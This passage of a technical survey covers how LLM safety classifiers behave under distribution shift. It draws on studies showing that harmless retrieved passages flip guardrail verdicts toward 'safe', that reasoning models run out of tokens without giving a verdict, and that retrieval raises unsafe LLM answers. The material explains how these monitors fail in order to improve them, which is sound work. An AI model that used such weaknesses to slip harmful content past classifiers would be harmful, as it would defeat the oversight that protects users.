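# Making LLM Safety Classifiers Robust to Distribution Shift: Prompting, Fine-Tuning and Their Limits

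## What is a safety classifier, and what is a shift in its input?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text going into or out of a large language model (LLM) as safe or unsafe. Many papers call it a "guardrail". Companies that run chat assistants and software agents use these classifiers to stop harmful requests before the LLM answers them, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Developers also train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, consider current training techniques not robust enough to suffice alone. An operator can also update a separate classifier without changing the LLM.

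The text a classifier receives in use often differs from its training data. A question may come with five encyclopedia passages attached, or as one line in an agent's log of several thousand words, and the classifier may then judge it differently even though the question is no more or less harmful. Researchers call this mismatch between training or test inputs and real inputs *distribution shift*.

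### Where the classifier sits and how it is built

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines the two positions formally. An input guardrail takes a user's query *x* and labels it safe or unsafe. An output guardrail takes the pair (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the LLM's response, and labels the response given the query. The tasks differ because a harmless question can receive a harmful answer, and a harmful question can receive a refusal. Some products cover both positions in one call. For example, the model described in NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* takes a prompt and an optional response, and returns a label for each.

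There are three common ways to build a safety classifier. A *guard model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early example. A *prompted classifier* is a general LLM that the operator instructs to label text, with no further training. It is easy to change but expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second LLM as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

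The distinction between guard models and prompted classifiers has become less clear. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models fine-tuned to reason from whatever written policy the operator supplies. They are trained as guard models, but operators use them much like prompted classifiers.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes an LLM's activations as its input. Activations are the long list of numbers that the LLM computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. Most of the computation has therefore already happened by the time the probe runs. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) has about 350,000 trainable parameters, while guard models usually have billions. *PGuard* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling classifiers "native" if they depend on the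 protected model's own computation and "external" if they run a separate model. Only someone with access to the LLM's internals can attach a probe to it.

### One call, step by step

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes four parts of the input to a guard model. The first is the task, which states whether to label the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is a numbered list of policy categories, such as violence and hate or criminal planning, with a plain description of what each one forbids and permits. The third is the conversation. The fourth is the required output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories on the next.

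In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The correct output is "safe" when the classifier is assessing the user's message, and "unsafe" with the category number for criminal planning when it is assessing the assistant's reply.

Behind the word lies a number. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the classifier's score comes from the logits of the tokens that matter. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard model from the French company Mistral AI, sets this out for a version of the task with a yes/no question, such as whether a document promotes violence. If $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ are the logits of the two answers, the safety score is

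$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

and the content counts as a violation when *s* exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. Suppose the logits are 2 and 1. The score is then about 0.73, a violation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A modest change in the logits, from whatever cause, can therefore reverse a verdict that lay near the threshold and leave a clear-cut one alone.

Operators choose the threshold to suit their purposes. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flags at most 5% of a set of harmless agent logs. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of both kinds of error, weighting false alarms most heavily. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, offers coarser control through a third label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

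### Error rates and calibration

Take an invented test of 1,000 items, of which 200 are truly unsafe.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Truly safe | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of unsafe items that the classifier labels safe, here 30 of 200, or 15%. Unsafe recall is the remaining 85%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe items that it labels unsafe, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Many papers report a single figure, F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, here 170 of 210). In this example F1 is about 0.83.

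A single metric can hide the effect of a shift. Suppose a change in the input pushes every score towards "safe", so that the classifier misses 32 more unsafe items and raises 32 fewer false alarms. Accuracy stays at 93%, but the false negative rate rises from 15% to 31%. The effect of an error rate also depends on how many items are unsafe. In live traffic where one message in a thousand is unsafe, a false positive rate of 5% means about 50 false alarms for each unsafe message, so operators often accept missing some unsafe messages to keep false alarms rare.

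*Calibration*, a separate property, is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nine in ten verdicts given with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A bin with an average confidence of 95% and 70% correct verdicts has a gap of 25 points.

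Confidence matters because many systems do more than block or pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, describe classifiers as routers, which block some cases automatically, pass others and send the doubtful ones to a reviewer. If confidence is too high on wrong verdicts, harmful text goes through with no review. If it is too low on correct ones, the review queue fills up. (Some papers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold, which only means choosing one on a set of examples kept aside for the purpose.)

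### The kinds of shift

Added documents are the most familiar source of shift because of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search component fetches the documents most relevant to the user's question and places them beside it for the LLM to use in its answer. A classifier placed before the search receives only the question, while one placed after it also receives the documents. She et al. call a classifier robust if adding harmless documents does not change its label. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the label does change.

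Rewording changes the text but keeps its meaning. "How do I open a lock without a key?" and "What's the way to get past a lock when the key is gone?" are the same request and should get the same label. The wording of the operator's instruction can also vary, so Mistral's developers drew at random from many phrasings of it during training.

Length has become a more pressing problem as inputs and outputs grow. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) gives the example of reasoning models, which produce thousands of tokens of intermediate working that a classifier may have to check. A harmful sentence makes up a smaller share of the input when it sits among thousands of harmless ones, an effect known as *dilution*.

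The same case can also appear in a different format. Pham and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to leak protected data. The intent may appear as a direct request in a chat, a tool call in an agent's log, or an unauthorised disclosure by one agent in a group. The log may be plain text or JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs.

Changing the source dataset changes several things at once. Public safety datasets come from different places and are labelled under different rules. *Shieldstral* describes a range from simple safe/unsafe flags to detailed schemes with many categories. Inan and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared Llama Guard with older moderation tools. Their scheme has a category for guns and illegal weapons, whereas Perspective API, a widely used service, focuses on toxicity and has no such category. A classifier may therefore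 score lower on a new dataset because the text is unfamiliar, or because the dataset uses a different definition of unsafe.

A change in policy differs from the other shifts because it can change the correct label. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* observes that the same content may be fine for a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. A classifier that always kept the same verdict would fail in such cases. Robustness to shift therefore cannot simply mean giving constant answers. Harmless documents, rewording, extra length and a new format should not change the correct label, so if the verdict changes under one of these shifts, either the old or the new verdict is wrong.

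Deliberate evasion also produces unfamiliar inputs, but it is a different problem from the ordinary shift discussed here, in which nobody chooses the input for its effect on the classifier. A search engine attaches an encyclopedia passage because it is relevant, and a conversation grows long because the user has a lot to ask. The error rate on a fair sample of such inputs is a reasonable guide to the error rate on the next sample. Someone trying to evade a classifier searches for the inputs on which it fails, so an average over typical inputs is a poor guide to that person's chances. She et al. make the same distinction when they study harmless retrieved documents and exclude attacks that plant malicious ones in the collection.

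### Why shift is to be expected

The training data of guard models largely explains why shift causes trouble. To build Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took only the first user message from each conversation in a public collection. They then generated new responses with one of Meta's own models, and an in-house team labelled the results. This gave 13,997 prompts and responses, a quarter of which they held back for evaluation. A model built this way is trained almost entirely on short, single exchanges.

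Datasets have since grown enormously. The figures below come from *Shieldstral* and from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models.

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | not given |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 2025 | 8 billion | 514,617 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million |
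| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.80 million |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | 54.1 million |

A training set can grow without covering more kinds of input. Qwen3Guard's training set covers many languages but consists only of prompts (41%) and responses (59%). Pham and colleagues write that most guard models learn from fixed prompt or response formats, and Chen and colleagues write that developers train and test them "almost exclusively on short text". Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, accepts up to 128,000 tokens, according to OpenRouter's *NVIDIA* (2026), a listing on a marketplace for model access. That limit does not show that the model was trained on inputs that long.

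The gap is partly due to cost. Kramár and colleagues left long inputs out of their probes' training set because including them would have raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results.

The models in the table were still standard points of comparison in 2026, along with WildGuard, PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. There are now also more specialised guard models, including AgentDoG for agent logs and DynaGuard for policies that the operator writes. General LLMs can also do this work, and *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 alongside guard models and commercial moderation services.

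### Where one can intervene

The instruction is the easiest thing to change. An operator can add a sentence telling the classifier to disregard retrieved documents, or ask a reasoning model to think for longer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises building the policy from instructions, definitions, criteria and short borderline examples. A probe can't be adjusted this way because it has no instruction.

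Developers can also change the training data. In *augmentation*, they add altered copies of existing examples and keep the original labels. The copies might be reworded, lengthened or recast as an agent's log. For Shieldstral, Mistral's developers formatted each prompt-response pair in a style drawn at random from seven families, so that the model would not depend on one set of markers.

Changing a classifier's architecture changes how it combines evidence. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens handles a long input differently from one that keeps only the highest score, even if both were trained on the same examples.

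The remaining option is to leave the classifier unchanged and change the system around it. An operator might split a long input into pieces before classification, or use a cascade, where a classifier that is cheap to run settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a model that costs more to run. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents such routing as a separate design decision, with its own thresholds and escalation paths. Changing the surrounding system is often the only option for customers of a closed moderation service, who control neither its weights nor its training data.

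## How often does harmless added text change the verdict?

In a study that first appeared in October 2025, researchers placed five Wikipedia passages beside each of several thousand harmful questions. On average, the classifiers they tested changed their verdict on about one question in nine, and most of the changes went from right to wrong. Harmless documents had come under suspicion because of an earlier, surprising finding about LLMs themselves.

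### Retrieval and the safety of the language model

Adding retrieved documents to a prompt can make an LLM less safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven LLMs, with and without five passages from English Wikipedia. The passages markedly changed the behavior of eight of the eleven, with large increases in unsafe answers. Meta's Llama-3-8B refuses nearly all such questions on its own, but with the passages its share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the categories of harm in which it gave them rose from 7 of 16 to all 16.

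Harmful passages explain only a small part of this. An and colleagues found that 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. With the other 94.7%, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time, so about four in five of its unsafe answers followed harmless passages. In one case, the user asked how to escape the police in a car chase, and the search returned encyclopedia text about car chases and a wartime fighter plane. The model had refused the question without the passages, but with them it wrote a guide, mostly from its own knowledge. An and colleagues suspect that safety training seldom covers summarising documents, so a model that has learned to refuse a question may not refuse it when it is presented as a summarising task.

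Llama Guard 2, which judged the answers in that study, is one of the classifiers that She and colleagues later found unstable under added documents. However, its input in both conditions contained only the question and the answer, not the passages, so this instability cannot have caused the increase.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) narrow this finding with a more controlled test in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where they chose the documents themselves instead of using a search engine. Each of five open models answered 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not, and with random harmless articles. All five were least safe with the article that contained the answer. Articles on the same topic without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models were safest with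 random articles, partly because they declined for lack of information. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. An and colleagues also counted a document as harmful only when two LLM judges agreed, so some passages that contained the answer may have been counted as safe.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) supports the general direction of this finding. It reports lower refusal rates in agents with retrieval, and a safety instruction recovered only part of the loss. The effect can reverse when the retrieved text is itself harmful, so that LLMs refuse innocent questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) aims to correct this problem.

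### The experiment on classifiers

If retrieval makes an LLM more likely to answer a harmful question, the classifier around it matters more. She et al. tested whether retrieved passages also affect the classifier. They used three guard models (Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4) and two of OpenAI's general reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), which they prompted to act as classifiers and set to low reasoning effort. All five received essentially the same instruction, with the 16 categories of harm that An et al. used.

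The 6,795 harmful queries came from seven public benchmarks, and nearly half came from one of these, AART. BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, picked the five best matches from 27.9 million Wikipedia passages of at least about 1,000 characters. A fixed template then joined the passages to the query.

For the input test, each classifier labelled every query twice, once alone and once with its passages. For the output test, eight LLMs answered the queries with passages, which gave 54,179 responses after the researchers dropped queries too long for a given model. Each classifier then labelled every unchanged response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages.

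Write $x$ for the query, $x_{RAG}$ for the query with its passages and $g$ for the classifier's label. Over a dataset $D$, the flip rate is

$$FR = \frac{|\{x \in D : g(x) \neq g(x_{RAG})\}|}{|D|}$$

For responses, $g(x, y)$ and $g(x_{RAG}, y)$ replace $g(x)$ and $g(x_{RAG})$. If $l$ is the correct label, a flip is negative when $g(x) = l$ and $g(x_{RAG}) \neq l$, and positive when $g(x) \neq l$ and $g(x_{RAG}) = l$. Because there are only two possible labels, every flip is either negative or positive.

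An operator could compute the flip rate on live traffic because it doesn't require correct labels. It measures only consistency, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have a flip rate of zero.

### What happened to the verdicts

The flip rate on queries averaged 10.9%, ranging from about 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 24% for Llama Guard 4, the newest guard model tested. On average, 72% of a classifier's flips were negative, and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Both general models flipped less often and missed fewer harmful queries than any guard model.

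On responses, the flip rate averaged 8.4%, ranging from 5% to 15%, and the classifiers ranked differently than on queries. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second steadiest on queries but the least steady on responses, at about 15%. Llama Guard 4 went from the least steady of its family on queries to the steadiest on responses. An operator who has tested a classifier only on queries therefore knows little about how it will behave on responses, or the reverse.

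The responses did not come with correct labels, so She and colleagues labelled a sample of flips by hand, taking 30 per classifier from responses to harmful queries and 10 from responses to safe ones. The table gives the number of negative flips.

| Classifier | Harmful queries (of 30) | Safe queries (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 | 7 |
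| gpt-oss-20b | 22 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23 | 3 |
| All five | 96 of 150 (64%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

The researchers checked only 150 of the roughly 23,000 flips that the output test on harmful queries must have produced across the five classifiers. If those 150 were a random sample, the 64% average has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is fairly safe to say that most flips were errors. The figures for single classifiers are much less certain. Llama Guard 2 had 17 errors in 30 flips, which is consistent with a true share of one half. Llama Guard 3's true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, and the added passages may well have improved its verdicts on balance.

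Labels for responses are also open to dispute. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three classifiers judge the same responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 or 0.48 between each of them and Google's ShieldGemma.

Text beside a response can also affect the verdict on it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model built on an LLM that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of the paper's tests, the user's prompt changed the verdict on the response in 6% of cases for LLaDA-Guard and in about 30% for WildGuard and several other conventional guard models. Models with separate templates for prompts and responses largely avoided the problem.

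### From flips to missed harm

A flip rate of 10.9% sounds like a measure of damage, but the damage depends on how the flips divide. When every query in a test is harmful, the relation is exact. A negative flip can then only go from "unsafe" to "safe", which adds one missed query, and a positive flip removes one. Take $N$ queries, with $a$ negative flips and $b$ positive ones. The flip rate is $FR = (a+b)/N$, the negative share is $n = a/(a+b)$, and the false negative rate changes by

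$$\Delta FNR = \frac{a-b}{N} = FR \times (2n - 1)$$

For Llama Guard 4, with a flip rate of 24% and a negative share of 90%, this gives 0.24 × 0.80, or about 19 points. Harmless passages caused it to miss nearly one more harmful query in every five. If half of the flips had been negative, its false negative rate would not have changed, and a test that reported only error rates would not have revealed the flips.

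This formula holds for each classifier separately, but not for averages across classifiers, because an average of products is not the product of the averages. That is why the published average flip rate of 10.9% and negative share of 72% give an increase of 4.8 points rather than the reported 7.3. For example, if one classifier flips on 20% of queries and 90% of those flips are negative, its miss rate rises by 16 points. If another flips on 2% and 54% of those flips are negative, its miss rate rises by 0.16 points. Their average flip rate is 11% and their average negative share is 72%, almost the same as in the study. Applying the formula to those averages gives 4.8 points, but the true average increase is 8.1.

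The same thing happened with the five real classifiers. Those that flipped more often also tended to flip in the wrong direction. Llama Guard 4 alone accounts for about 3.8 of the 7.3 points. The 7.3-point figure implies that about 83% of all the input flips in the study were negative. The 72% figure is lower because it gives a classifier that hardly ever flips the same weight as one that flips on a quarter of the queries.

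### Which part of the added text matters?

She et al. varied the number of passages from one to ten. A single passage produced most of the flips. Three of the five classifiers showed almost no further change on queries, and Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of passages. On responses, the flip rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, while the other classifiers' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that neither length nor the number of passages is likely to be the main cause of the instability.

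That conclusion holds for the number of flips but not for their direction. One passage is nearly enough to make Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 inconsistent, but it takes several to make them consistently miss harmful queries. Between one passage and ten, the negative share on queries rose from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4. By the identity, Llama Guard 3's flips almost cancelled out with one passage, while with ten about half of its flip rate became additional missed harm. For Llama Guard 4, that proportion rose from a tenth to nearly nine tenths.

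The relevance of the added text made only a modest difference. Replacing the search results with random Wikipedia passages lowered the flip rate on queries for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models but raised it for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. On responses, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every classifier except gpt-oss-120b. Text about the same subject may distract a classifier a little more than unrelated text. This differs from what Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw in LLMs, where random articles gave the safest results. An LLM given irrelevant documents can reply that it has not found the answer, whereas a classifier still has to choose a label.

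Most classifiers had somewhat lower flip rates when the search used Contriever, which matches texts by a learned representation of their meaning, instead of a method that matches shared words. The ranking of the classifiers stayed much the same.

The model that wrote the response also affects how often the verdict flips, though in no obvious pattern. Responses from Google's Gemma-7B led to the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in gpt-oss-20b. She et al. don't explain why. They found that verdicts flipped less often for responses written with random passages than for those written with relevant ones, perhaps because the former were more obviously safe or harmful.

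None of these factors accounts for most of the effect, and the study did not vary another possible cause, the template that joins the passages to the query. The template adds headings for the documents and the question, and an instruction to answer the question using "your own knowledge and the following documents". The bare query has neither, so every comparison between a bare and an augmented query changes the framing as well as the content. The instruction alone might make a harmful request look like a routine exercise, much as An and colleagues suspect happens with LLMs. The study did not test the template without passages, so it cannot show how much of the 10.9% comes from the passages. Its figures measure the effect of a typical RAG input as a whole, which is what an operator would meet in practice, better than they measure the effect of harmless documents alone.

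### Safe queries and the push towards "safe"

A classifier that has become more lenient and one that has become less accurate both miss more harm, so a test with only harmful queries cannot distinguish them. She et al. therefore repeated the experiment with 1,569 safe queries. Input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, somewhat more often than on harmful queries, but only 33% of these flips were negative.

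On a safe query, a negative flip changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", so the other two thirds of flips on safe queries went to "safe" and corrected false alarms. On harmful queries, an average of 72% of flips also went to "safe", but these were mistakes. She and colleagues take both results as a sign that harmless text pushes verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query. When every query is safe, the same identity applies to the false positive rate. Using the averages, it gives a fall of about five points, but this is only a rough estimate for the reason given above.

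This interpretation fits the input results well. Five passages total at least 5,000 characters, and a typical harmful question is a sentence or two, so nearly everything the classifier reads is harmless. It also fits the results for Llama Guard 4, whose verdicts flipped most on harmful queries and least on safe ones. If a classifier already labels most safe queries correctly, it has few false alarms that adding passages could remove.

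However, more than a quarter of the flips on harmful queries (averaged across classifiers) and a third of those on safe queries went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the passages did not simply lower every score by the same amount. An operator could compensate for a uniform drop by lowering the threshold for inputs that contain documents, but no change of threshold would undo flips in both directions.

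The safe queries were also unusually difficult. They came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard-1K, two benchmarks of harmless requests that models may refuse because they sound dangerous. Many probably score close to the classifier's threshold. Verdicts on ordinary harmless requests, such as those for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, would presumably change much less often.

There is only weak evidence that harmless passages push verdicts on responses towards "safe". Of the 200 flips that She and colleagues labelled by hand, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", which is close to an even split. The passages made the verdicts in that sample less accurate, but not much more lenient overall.

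### When should a document change the verdict?

All of this assumes that adding documents does not change the correct verdict. She et al. limit the assumption to general-purpose classifiers, whose verdict should depend on the harm in the query or the response and not on harmless text nearby. For harmful queries this is hard to dispute. Under their instruction, the classifier judges whether the user's message contains unsafe content, and adding an encyclopedia passage cannot remove content that is already there. Some of the retrieved passages may have been harmful themselves, as a few were in An et al.'s study, but that would be a reason to label the message unsafe, so it could not justify the negative flips.

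The right verdict on a response is less clear-cut, because it can depend on the documents. The study's categories include unauthorised practice of law, tailored financial advice, and misinformation. An and colleagues point out that answering a legal question from the documents may not count as unauthorised practice if they are legal statutes. A passage can also show that a doubtful claim in the response is true, or that a plausible one is false. In such cases, a classifier that ignored the documents would judge the response consistently but incorrectly.

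A document may also supply knowledge that the classifier lacks. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models 194 prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, chosen so that judging each prompt required understanding the term. Adding a short explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. The explanation didn't change the correct label but helped the classifiers find it. Alloula and colleagues use the same measure that She and colleagues call the flip rate, but they call it sensitivity, and some of it is desirable in their setting.

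They also found that short, irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in F1. This seems to contradict the results with random Wikipedia passages, but the explanations were far shorter, and F1 can stay steady when flips cancel out. On a second, multilingual set of prompts, the models kept their verdict on more than 70% of items when context was added, so almost 30% could have flipped.

Added facts can even reverse the correct label. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, give the example of an agent that waits for a computer process to finish instead of stopping it. Waiting is normally the cautious choice, but it is harmful if the process is encrypting a company's files. In 24 scenarios of this kind, three safety classifiers given only the proposed action detected none of the harmful ones. A judge also given the state of the system detected all 24 and raised no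 false alarms. The sample is tiny, and Choi and Kwon present the judge as an upper bound.

The relevant fact may concern the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, evaluators rated LLMs' financial and health advice on a seven-point scale. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user scored the answers 5 ("safe"), while those who knew that the user was highly vulnerable scored the same answers 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). If a search had fetched that user's records, moving the verdict towards "unsafe" would have been an improvement.

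These cases do not account for the failures that She and colleagues found. A general article about car chases contains nothing that should change a verdict, and most output flips were still negative when judged against the hand labels, which record the correct verdict instead of assuming that it should not change. But these cases do limit what a low flip rate can prove. A developer could reach zero by training a classifier to ignore everything except the query, and that classifier would miss the encrypted files. Tests therefore need both pairs in which the label should change and pairs in which it should not. *CASE-Bench* (Guangzhi Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Stanford AIMS Lab lists on its website, provides pairs in which it should change. It presents each of 450 harmful-looking queries once in a safe context and once in an unsafe one. About 21 people labelled each item.

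## Do better instructions or more reasoning help?

When harmless documents mislead a classifier, the simplest remedy is to tell it to ignore them. Another is to let a reasoning model think longer before giving a verdict. She and colleagues tried both on classifiers from their retrieval experiment. Each reduced flips a little, but neither came close to eliminating them, and the new instructions changed the mix of flips in a way that can leave more harm undetected.

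### An instruction to ignore the documents

The original instruction told the classifier to check the user's messages for unsafe content and to assess only the last one. The retrieved passages and the question arrive together in that last message, and the instruction did not distinguish between them. The revised instruction tells the classifier that the message may mix retrieved documents with the user's query, and that it should ignore the documents and classify only the actual request. A note beside the message repeats this. The version for responses has similar rules and tells the classifier to judge the LLM's answer in the context of the actual request.

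On responses, the new instruction lowered the flip rate of all five classifiers. On queries, it lowered the flip rate of only three, and the share of flips that were negative rose for four of the five. She and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough by itself, but say that a more carefully written one might do better.

A classifier can flip fewer labels and still miss more harmful queries if a larger share of its flips are negative. For a hypothetical classifier that is given only harmful queries, the change in the false negative rate is $\Delta FNR = FR \times (2n - 1)$, where $FR$ is the flip rate and $n$ is the share of flips that are negative.

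| | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10% | 8% |
| Negative share of flips | 70% | 85% |
| Correct verdicts lost, per 100 queries | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected, per 100 queries | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Rise in false negative rate | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

The new instruction hardly reduces the number of correct verdicts that the documents turn into wrong ones. It mostly removes the flips that corrected wrong verdicts. With 8% of verdicts flipping, the share of flips that are negative would have to stay below 75% for the documents to add less missed harm than before.

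The rise in the last row is measured from the classifier's miss rate on bare queries. If the new instruction also lowered that rate, the classifier could miss less harm in total despite the rise. An operator choosing between two instructions should compare their false negative rates on inputs that include the documents, rather than their flip rates.

In the original experiment, harmless passages corrected more false alarms on safe queries than they caused, so an instruction that worked perfectly would bring the corrected ones back. The results that She and colleagues give for the revised instructions cover harmful queries, so they don't show how many false alarms would return.

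### More time to think

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text they write before answering. She et al. raised it from low to high and repeated the experiment. The flip rate of gpt-oss-120b fell by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. The model had flipped on only about 3% of queries before, so the drop amounts to roughly a sixth of its flips there.

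Unlike the new instructions, high effort also lowered the negative share on queries, by 15.6% on average. This multiplies the benefit of a lower flip rate. If a model went from a flip rate of 3% with 75% negative to 2.5% with 60% negative (again, invented figures), the documents' contribution to missed harm would fall from 1.5 points to 0.5. The change in flip rate alone may therefore understate how much reasoning helped. Most of the remaining flips were still negative, however, and the model still missed more harmful queries with documents than without. It also had little room to improve, because it rarely flipped even at low effort.

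The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no final verdict in about 20% of cases because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. She and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In a working system, this failure would matter far more than half a point of flips. If the system lets inputs through when there is no verdict, up to a fifth of harmful queries could pass for this reason alone. If it blocks them, and the failure is as common on safe queries, the false positive rate will be at least 20%.

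Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calls it "token-budget starvation" and treats it as a silent failure because the monitor stops working without an obvious error. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step before judging whether an input was malicious. On malicious inputs, the model never produced a readable verdict because its output ended first. A larger token budget would presumably recover many of these verdicts, but it would also increase delay and cost.

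### Guard models trained to reason

Training a guard model to reason about safety is different from raising a general model's reasoning effort. GuardReasoner (2025) popularised this kind of training. Its training examples contain a written chain of reasoning as well as the correct label, and the model learns to write out its reasoning before each verdict.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested what the reasoning chain contributes. Earlier comparisons had mixed the effect of reasoning with differences in model size, data and training method. Na trained the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in two ways on GuardReasoner's public corpus of 127,465 examples. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other only the verdict. Their F1 scores, averaged over three training runs, were 81.35 and 81.42. A third model, which reads the whole text at once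 and outputs only a label, reached 82.90 with about a third as many parameters and roughly a hundredth of the computation.

Na also examined when the model reaches its verdict. A probe trained on the model's internal state at the verdict gave much the same reading on states near the start of its reasoning. When Na had the model generate its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Much of the reasoning seems to justify a verdict the model has already reached.

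This is relevant to added documents, though Na did not test them. If a guard model reaches its verdict while reading the input, the documents have already influenced that verdict before it starts to reason, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it little chance to correct the mistake. But Na's benchmarks consist of ordinary prompts and responses, which Na acknowledges may be too easy for reasoning to help. The label-only model reads at most 512 tokens, less than half the length of the five passages in the retrieval experiment, so its high score is not evidence that it could handle them.

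Reasoning guards have done better in some tests on unfamiliar datasets. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, a model trained to weigh two competing hypotheses about an input before choosing a label. Its full training method gave the best result in 8 of 12 comparisons on datasets outside its training data. Part of the gain came from a modified training objective, which improved 17 of 18 results when the reasoning style stayed the same.

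A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), trained a model called LR-Guard to do this reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER in four of six tests on unfamiliar datasets, so generalisation does not seem to depend on writing the reasoning out. *RealGuard* (2026) also uses internal vectors and reports reaching verdicts 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner.

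The shift in these results is a change of dataset. They do not measure whether a guard gives the same verdict on a question when five encyclopedia passages are added to it. A guard could learn to recognise harm in a new set of questions and still miss it when the question is surrounded by harmless text.

Reasoning can also make a classifier worse at the low false-positive rates that operators need when unsafe messages are rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning generally improved AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier's scores separate safe from unsafe items across all thresholds. But when the threshold allowed fewer than 1% false positives, the models did better without reasoning. In one example, a model grew steadily more confident that a safe input was unsafe as it reasoned. A few confident errors like this force the operator to raise the threshold, and the classifier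 then misses more unsafe messages. Na found a similar loss of recall at strict thresholds and attributes it to scores clustering near 0 and 1, which leaves few scores in between for a threshold to separate.

### Does new wording move the threshold or improve the judgment?

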